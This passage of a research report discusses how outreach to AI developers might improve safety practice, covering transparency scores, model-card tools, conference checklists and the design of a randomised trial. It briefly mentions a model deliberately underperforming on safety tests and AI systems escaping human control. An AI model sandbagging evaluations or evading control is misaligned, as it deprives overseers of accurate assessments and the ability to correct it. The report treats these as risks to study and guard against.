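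Most of the fall in the Index's average score between 2024 and 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. Nine companies were scored in both years, and their average fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The four companies new to the Index in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22, and none submitted a report.

The researchers had also made the questions harder. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have. But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power and AI21 Labs published how much energy it used in training. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025.

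Companies also responded very differently to the same feedback. IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency. They also note industry-wide pressures, such as copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their training data.

The best evidence that the feedback itself had an effect comes from within the 2025 edition. After seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 questions, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. This happened within a few months, so outside events had less time to affect the scores. But new disclosure accounts for only part of the 9.7-point rise, because some of it came from companies correcting the researchers' mistakes, and the researchers also made a few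 changes of their own to keep the scoring consistent.

In 2024, 14 of 19 companies submitted a report (74%), but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did (30%). One company that declined said its team was too busy. The companies that submitted reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled.

That gap overstates the benefit of taking part. Anyone can check the answers to six of the questions, such as whether a company has released its weights. The companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 points on these six questions and the others averaged 3.5, so the ones that took part were probably more open to begin with.

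The Index mostly measures disclosure, and a company can gain points without making anything safer. For example, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. The question closest to a safety practice is how the company prevents people from stealing its model's weights. Eight of the 13 companies answered it adequately, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the Index. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The two studies covered different companies, and describing a security measure doesn't show that it works.

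### Prompts for better model cards

Hugging Face has long encouraged developers to write model cards by displaying each model's description under the heading "Model Card" and offering training on what to include. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) found little sign that this worked. The study compared 132 documents from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub. The Hugging Face cards covered about as much as GitHub descriptions not presented as model cards, and only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias. GitHub developers who chose to write model cards covered more, but they were probably already more interested in documentation.

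Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, a tool that shows the recommended sections of a model card beside a developer's code. It explains each section, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before the card is exported. The researchers randomly assigned 16 people who had shared at least one model to work for about an hour with or without the tool. Both groups had heard about model cards beforehand.

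Three of the eight people with the tool wrote something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. If three of the 16 would have done so anyway, all three would be in the tool group by chance one time in ten, so the result is suggestive at best. The tool did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in each card, and people with the tool corrected 9 of 24 errors, while those without it corrected 10 of 24.

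Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory study is a poor way to test a reminder, because taking part already reminds every participant. The participants were also documenting a practice model that nobody would use. The study measured what they wrote when asked to complete a model card, not whether they would document their next model differently or test it for misuse.

A second experiment tested whether documentation affects a model's downloads, so it is evidence about users rather than developers. In November 2022 a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Liang and colleagues compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In one batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant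 change. In the other, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

The Thanksgiving holiday is unlikely to explain the difference between the batches, though Liang and colleagues suggest it may have hidden an effect in the larger one. The batches went online a week apart, the holiday fell within three weeks of both, and the comparison models went through it too.

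The developers of the 42 models did nothing in this experiment, so it isn't evidence about how to change their behaviour. At most, an educator could use it to argue to developers that a good card might attract more users. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, which suggests that an outsider could do much of the work for a busy developer, although an outsider can't report the results of a safety evaluation that nobody has carried out.

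### What staff say gets in the way

Research on people who work on AI describes their problems much more often than it tests solutions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of company staff published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover safety, fairness, privacy and other aspects of what companies call responsible AI. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

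Staff have become more aware of responsible AI, and companies increasingly use guidelines, documentation and software tools for it. But many staff still lack training, and support from their organisations is uneven. The tools often don't suit a team's product or way of working. Staff also find it hard to involve outsiders such as users and experts in other fields.

A visitor could help with some of these barriers by teaching a method or adapting a tool to a team's product. Visiting an engineer would achieve less if a manager won't allow time for the work. The review can't show how much each barrier matters, because staff described their own workplaces and may have found it easier to blame the organisation than their own habits. The evidence is also mostly Western, and only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

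Some employees try to promote responsible practices among their colleagues. These internal champions are the nearest equivalent in a company to opinion leaders, but they may have volunteered or been picked by a manager, and may have no special standing among the people who build the models. Interviews can show whether colleagues appreciate a champion, but to find out whether the champion changes their work, a company would have to compare teams that have one with similar teams that don't.

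## Which outreach designs could change safety practice among AI researchers

Outreach to doctors has tended to work under five conditions: (1) the profession agrees on what good practice is, (2) doctors make the same decision repeatedly and records show what they chose, (3) the decision is theirs to make, (4) many of them are not yet making it as recommended, and (5) they trust whoever brings the message. No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so the list is only an inference from which programmes succeeded and which failed.

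Qualitative research on health staff supports most of it. *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)* (Brown, Gude and colleagues, 2019) draws 42 hypotheses from 65 papers about 73 feedback programmes. For example, feedback works better when its goal matters to the recipients, is within their control and leaves them room to improve. Interviews are good evidence of why people ignored a report, but weaker evidence of how much each condition matters.

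### How far AI research meets the conditions

An agreed standard is the hardest condition to meet in both universities and companies. Researchers have public sets of harmful requests, such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, for testing whether a model refuses them. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, found no single broad protocol that developers apply consistently. Developers differ in the attacks they try, the number of attempts they allow, and who or what judges the answers. Some companies have written their own safety policies, which a colleague can at least cite.

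Doctors may see several colds a day, whereas a university group might release a model only every few months. If a visit takes place in March and the next release is in November, the group may have forgotten the advice by then. Its practice is well documented, though, in papers and model cards that anyone can read. Company staff make relevant decisions more often, such as whether to test a new version before colleagues start using it, but outsiders see only what the company publishes.

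University researchers also have more freedom to act than company staff, who may need approval for the test, the release and the publication. Outreach to company staff should therefore ask for something they control, such as running a test and putting the result in an internal report, even though outsiders can't count such reports. There is little evidence on how much staff can decide for themselves.

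Safety practice has plenty of room to improve, since only 4 of 13 large companies published a risk evaluation with their flagship model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of ten models from leading developers of open-weight models. For six of them, the documentation described how the developer had selected or filtered training data for safety, sometimes in one to three sentences. Developers generally did not report testing for tampering, in which someone alters a model to remove its safeguards. But a low rate doesn't always mean neglect. Some Minnesota doctors had good reasons to withhold clot-dissolving drugs, and a group releasing a small translation model may have good reasons not to test whether it explains how to make weapons.

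Strangers have trouble earning researchers' trust. Only 2.3% of the researchers Arkose emailed responded. Gates's emails offered researchers payment for an interview and did not mention AI safety, but the response rate was still very low. Suspicion of AI safety therefore can't fully explain why so few researchers respond.

The messenger's background may also matter. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. Those with a technical focus tended to value research on human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The survey covered research methods, not messengers, but the results suggest that engineers would listen more readily to someone who trains models than to a social scientist.

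An outside programme should start with university groups that release models, because they meet more of the conditions than company staff do. In a company, the employer would have to run the programme or at least allow it.

### The lack of agreed guidelines

Few AI safety practices have as much research behind them as the treatments that visitors promoted to doctors, so a critic could fairly object that a visitor would only be spreading an opinion. If the opinion were wrong, successful outreach would do harm, as visits promoting lidocaine after heart attacks might once have done.

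A programme can avoid much of this dispute by asking for something narrow. Suppose a university group further trains an open-weight model on medical text. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if nobody intends it. A visitor could ask the group to test the model on the same few hundred harmful requests before and after the training and publish both results on the model card.

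Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction and someone who worries only about fraud can both see why this is useful. They don't have to agree on how safe a model must be, because the group only reports what it found.

Other narrow practices would suit other developers. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, which matters mainly to the few companies whose models might help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

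Experts also seem to agree on a good deal, despite the lack of a common test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a high level of agreement on what to research, and states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If that is right, some practices are worth spreading now. But it also argues that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers, which an outreach visitor cannot provide.

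Outreach that promotes one narrow practice, such as running a safety benchmark, leaves much of safety unaddressed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a model is safe to deploy. A model that refuses 98% of the harmful requests on a fixed list may still comply when someone rewords one, and readers could mistake a good score for proof of safety.

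*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that scores on safety benchmarks often rise because models become more capable. A developer can then report progress on safety without having worked on it. Comparing one model before and after further training partly avoids this problem. The paper also raises the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in a test, which this comparison does not rule out.

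A bigger drawback is that the practices sceptics accept most readily may do least to prevent a catastrophe if the sceptics are wrong. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control would want developers to monitor their systems closely, protect weights from theft and sometimes delay a release. Individual researchers rarely make those decisions. A programme could therefore get every university group to publish a misuse test and still reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly. The programme would at least show whether outreach can change AI researchers' practice when the change takes real work.

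### Five possible designs

The effects in the table are rough guesses based on the medical results, with some allowance for the extra work a misuse test involves. The costs are also approximate.

| Design | Request | Outcome to count | Likely effect | Main way it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one visit about one practice | Test your next model for misuse and publish the result | Share of releases with a test result | 0 to 5 points among those who accept | Few accept, or the person visited can't decide | $400 to $1,000 per visit |
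| Colleague nominated within a lab or subfield | Make the test part of how the group releases models | Share of the whole lab's releases with a result | 0 to 10 points | The colleague lends a name and does little else | A survey, training and several days of the colleague's time |
| Private peer comparison from public papers and model cards | Add the test missing from your last release | Share of later releases with a result | 0 to 3 points | Recipients ignore it or add a disclaimer | Perhaps $5 to $20 per recipient, mostly for checking |
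| Prompt inside conference submission | State whether you tested the model and where the result is | Share of papers with a result, not only a statement | Nearly 100% for a compulsory statement, 0 to 5 points for testing | Box-ticking | Little per paper, but the organisers must agree |
| Visit with feedback and a ready-made tool | Run this tool on your next model | Share of releases with a result others could repeat | 3 to 10 points among those who accept | Groups stop when the support ends | $1,000 to $2,000 per group, plus the tool |

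One-to-one visits are most useful when researchers skip the same safety practice for different reasons. One group may lack computing power, another may assume that the original developer has already tested the model, and a third may fear that a bad result will put reviewers off. A visitor can find out which reason applies and offer the right help. But in the better recent studies, visits alone changed prescribing by a median of only 1.6 points, and choosing a different drug is less work than running an experiment. A visit to a doctoral student may also achieve nothing if the supervisor decides what the group publishes.

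**Nominated colleagues.** This design has the largest medical effects, with a median of about 7 points when both groups otherwise received the same interventions. Those results come mostly from hospitals, and the closest equivalent is probably a laboratory whose members share code and work in the same rooms. One respected member could change the model card template or the shared model release script, and the software would then prompt everyone else. In a subfield spread over many universities, the nominee might do little more than endorse a document, an approach that mostly failed with doctors.

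The survey should ask whom people consult about testing and releasing models, because someone colleagues admire for theoretical work may have no influence on those decisions. For company staff, this is probably the best of the five designs, since the nominee already has access and knows who makes the decisions. The employer would still have to allow time for the outreach.

Feedback comparing researchers with their peers can be based on public documents, so the programme can send it even to people who would never agree to a visit. Cochrane's review favours feedback on an individual's own practice, but papers and models usually have several authors. Writing to both the lead author and the head of the group would reduce the chance that each leaves it to the other to act.

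It would be better to compare each AI group with the best groups of similar size in its own subfield than with the average. If only 20% of groups publish a misuse test, the other 80% would learn from an accurate comparison with the average that they are normal, which may reassure them. England's letter to doctors avoided this problem because it could tell them that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics than theirs.

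Brown and colleagues also found that recipients check the data behind feedback and dismiss the feedback if they think the data are wrong. A letter should therefore list the releases counted, quote the relevant passages and invite corrections. It should also stay private. Staff in one American hospital thought that publishing their results before they had a chance to improve might seem punitive.

Conferences can make every author answer a question. ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, made a limitations section compulsory from late 2022. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 95 of the 15,944 papers accepted since then (0.60%) lacked one, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. The paper's totals imply that only two or three hundred papers at the five previous conferences had such a section. None of the outreach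 to doctors had an effect that large, but the conferences imposed a rule, and organisers can easily check whether a section exists.

Getting authors to think about their answers is harder. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed authors' checklists for EMNLP 2025. One question asks whether the paper discusses the potential risks of the work, and 53% of authors did not answer "yes". That figure probably overstates the neglect. They mention only 223 "no" answers among 1,809 main-track checklists, so most of the 53% apparently chose "not applicable", which may be right for a paper on grammar.

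There are clearer signs of box-ticking. Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations were blank or had ten words or fewer. In 281 of the main-track checklists (15.5%), authors ruled out a whole topic and then answered "yes" to a question within it. The paper's abstract gives 6% for such contradictions, but the count supports the higher figure. Some authors cited their limitations section as a discussion of risk when it covered only technical problems. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found the same statement about AI use, word for word, in 95 submissions to another conference, ICLR 2026.

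Checklists may work for simple facts, but the evidence from AI conferences is weak. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, but the rise began before the conferences introduced checklists or similar guidelines. For seven kinds of information, they compared the yearly trend before and after each conference introduced them. The trend was more favourable afterwards in only 15 of 35 comparisons, no better than chance.

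Descriptions of computer hardware were the exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that included one rose by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year afterwards. The only item that improved in the *PLOS ONE* trial was also a factual one, the description of how the animals were kept. In both cases, authors probably had the information already and only had to write it down, whereas a misuse test has to be run before it can be reported.

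On its paper checklist, NeurIPS already asks authors whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), which studied software that helps authors with the checklist, reproduces the question. Another general question would probably lead authors to write more statements but run few tests. A better prompt would resemble the feedback at ICLR. Software would notify authors that their paper releases a model without a misuse test and link to a tool. The notice would have to arrive weeks before the deadline, because few people start a new experiment just before it.

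One design combines a visit with feedback on what is missing and a tool that reduces the work. The visitor deals with any other obstacles. In the trials that Rome and colleagues reviewed, packages had a better record than visits alone, though this comparison was not randomised. For university groups, this design has the best chance of a measurable effect. It makes sense to test the whole package first. If it works, a later trial could isolate the effect of the visit by giving every group the feedback and the tool and randomising only the visit.

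### How many people a trial would need

The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

p₁ is the share who follow the practice without outreach, and p₂ is the share who follow it with outreach. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The last bracket corrects for clustering, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation.

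If each group has five people and ρ is 0.05, the clustering correction is 1.2. For a rise in the share following the practice from 20% at baseline to 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025 × 1.2, or about 1,310 people.

| Effect to detect, percentage points | People per arm | Groups per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 70 |
| 5 | 1,310 | 262 |
| 2.7 (median for feedback to doctors) | 4,330 | 866 |
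| 0.115 | 2.3 million | 456,000 |

The last row is for a programme that randomises invitations when only 2.3% of people respond, as with Arkose. A visit that raises the practice by 5 percentage points among those who accept raises it by only 0.115 points among everyone invited (0.023 × 5). Detecting that would take about 2.3 million people in each arm, or 1.9 million without the clustering correction, and there are not that many AI researchers to invite.

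A programme can avoid this by first recruiting groups that agree to a visit, then randomly assigning them to have it now or join a waiting list. The result applies only to willing groups, but a voluntary programme can't visit any others.

Alternatively, the programme can send feedback to everyone assigned to it without needing a reply. Some people will still ignore it, but 4,330 per arm is feasible, since the trial of AI-written feedback on arXiv covered 31,020 papers.

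A conference could also randomise its own submissions, as Kim and colleagues did at ICML, which accepted roughly 6,500 papers. If one in ten of those released a model, about 650 would be eligible for a trial of a practice that applies only to model releases. That is enough to detect an effect of around 9 percentage points, before correcting for groups that submit several papers. Even a very large conference may therefore be only just large enough to test a practice that applies to few of its papers.

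### A feasible trial

**Units and recruitment.** The trial would randomise university research groups that release open-weight models, because they control their own releases and leave a public record. A group would qualify if it had released at least three conversational models in the previous year.

The outcome is then measured per release rather than per person, which changes the required sample size. Chae and colleagues found that model cards from one developer were similar, so the correlation between a group's releases could be far above 0.05. If each group releases five models a year and the correlation is 0.5, the clustering correction is 3, and a trial needs 174 groups per arm to detect a 10-point difference, instead of the 70 needed at a correlation of 0.05.

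About 350 groups in total would therefore be a sensible target. If the correlation were only 0.05, the same trial could detect an effect of about 6 points. The trial could still miss an effect of the size that visits usually have on doctors, so a non-significant result wouldn't show that outreach fails.

Recruiting 350 groups at a response rate of 2.3% would mean emailing more than 15,000 group leaders, so conference organisers or well-known researchers would have to send the invitations instead. The number of visits is manageable, as Arkose's staff spoke to 311 people in 18 months. At Arkose's cost of about $1,000 per call, the first 350 visits would cost about $350,000, excluding the tool and the assessment of results.

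Groups in the first arm would get a visit from someone who trains models, a private comparison of their last few releases with those of the best similar groups, and a tool that runs the misuse test before and after training. They would also get a short reminder every two months for half a year.

Groups in the other arm would get the same kind of help with a different subject, such as recording which software versions they used. After 12 months, the two arms would swap. Some of the medical trials that Rome and colleagues reviewed used a similar design, in which each group of doctors served as the control for the other. Both arms get attention and know they are in a study, so a difference between them can't be explained by either of those things.

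**Outcome and follow-up.** The main outcome would be the share of models released in the following 12 months with a misuse test result and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. A general disclaimer would not count. The reminders stop at six months, so the second half of the year would show whether the practice lasts without them.

Two people who don't know which arm a group is in would grade each release, and a third would settle disagreements. Hair and colleagues used this arrangement for the *PLOS ONE* checklist trial. They trained their assessors on ten manuscripts with known answers and removed the completed checklists from the papers before grading. The AI trial would also need to hide such clues, because a results table in the tool's usual format would reveal a group's arm. Someone outside the grading team could first copy all results into a standard form.

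A language model could do the first reading. In Coakley and colleagues' study, a language model scored above 90% on a combined measure of missed and false detections for six of nine kinds of information. People should still check every release that appears to include a test, because telling a real test from a mention of one is harder than finding a link to code.

Researchers talk to one another and write papers together, so outreach to one group could also influence the control groups. To limit this, groups that share a department or a senior researcher should go into the same arm. A model with authors from both arms should count towards the group whose account released it, under a rule fixed in advance. The tool would probably have to be public, so control groups might find it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Asking at the end who had used the tool would show how serious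 this problem was.

Group leaders would consent to a study of how researchers document models, in which their groups would get help on two subjects in random order. The study team would tell them that it will read their public releases, but not which subject is the main one. Students should be free not to attend even if their leader has agreed, and the team should not report results for named groups.

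Trials that send researchers feedback without first asking them raise harder ethical questions. Hair and colleagues could not find a university ethics committee that considered their trial within its remit, so they asked the *BMJ*'s committee for an informal opinion. Most of its members thought it ethical to keep authors unaware of the trial while it ran. That trial only changed how a journal handled manuscripts, so the opinion may not apply to unsolicited criticism of a researcher's safety record.

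*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends putting anonymised data on each participant in a public archive. But in a trial of outreach to AI researchers, a release date and a test score would be enough to identify a group, so the team could instead publish its methods and combined results and let other researchers check the full data under a confidentiality agreement.

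To guard against box-ticking, the graders should read the papers and model cards themselves rather than rely on forms the group has filled in. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found contradictions between completed checklists and the published papers, although only three papers in its sample included a checklist.

Open weights allow a much stronger check. The team could download a random tenth of the tested models, run the same test and see whether the results match. It could also search for identical passages across groups, which would have exposed the 95 copied statements at ICLR.

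Groups might improve their figures in other ways. Brown and colleagues describe health staff who manipulated records or changed which patients counted, and others who neglected problems outside the feedback. AI groups could similarly call a model a "preview" so that it doesn't count, or test for misuse while writing less about other limitations. The team should therefore count every release, whatever its label, and grade the rest of the model card too.

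**Backlash.** *Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services* states that there are virtually no reports of harmful side effects from feedback without financial incentives. It relies on an earlier Cochrane review for this, but Reiff and colleagues found harm when they asked doctors how they felt.

The trial should end with an anonymous survey of everyone in both arms, including people who skipped the visit. The organisers could also offer each group another session on an unrelated subject and count how many accept. If fewer groups in the misuse-testing arm accept, the visits have probably lost the organisers some goodwill, even if the survey answers are polite.

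People who ignore or refuse the invitation might also come to think worse of AI safety, and the trial would not measure this because it would not include them. If the organisers recruit by mass email, they could invite a random half of the list first. Before inviting the other half, they could send everyone an unrelated request and compare the two halves' response rates. With about 4,600 people in each half, they could detect a fall in the response rate from 2.3% to 1.5%.
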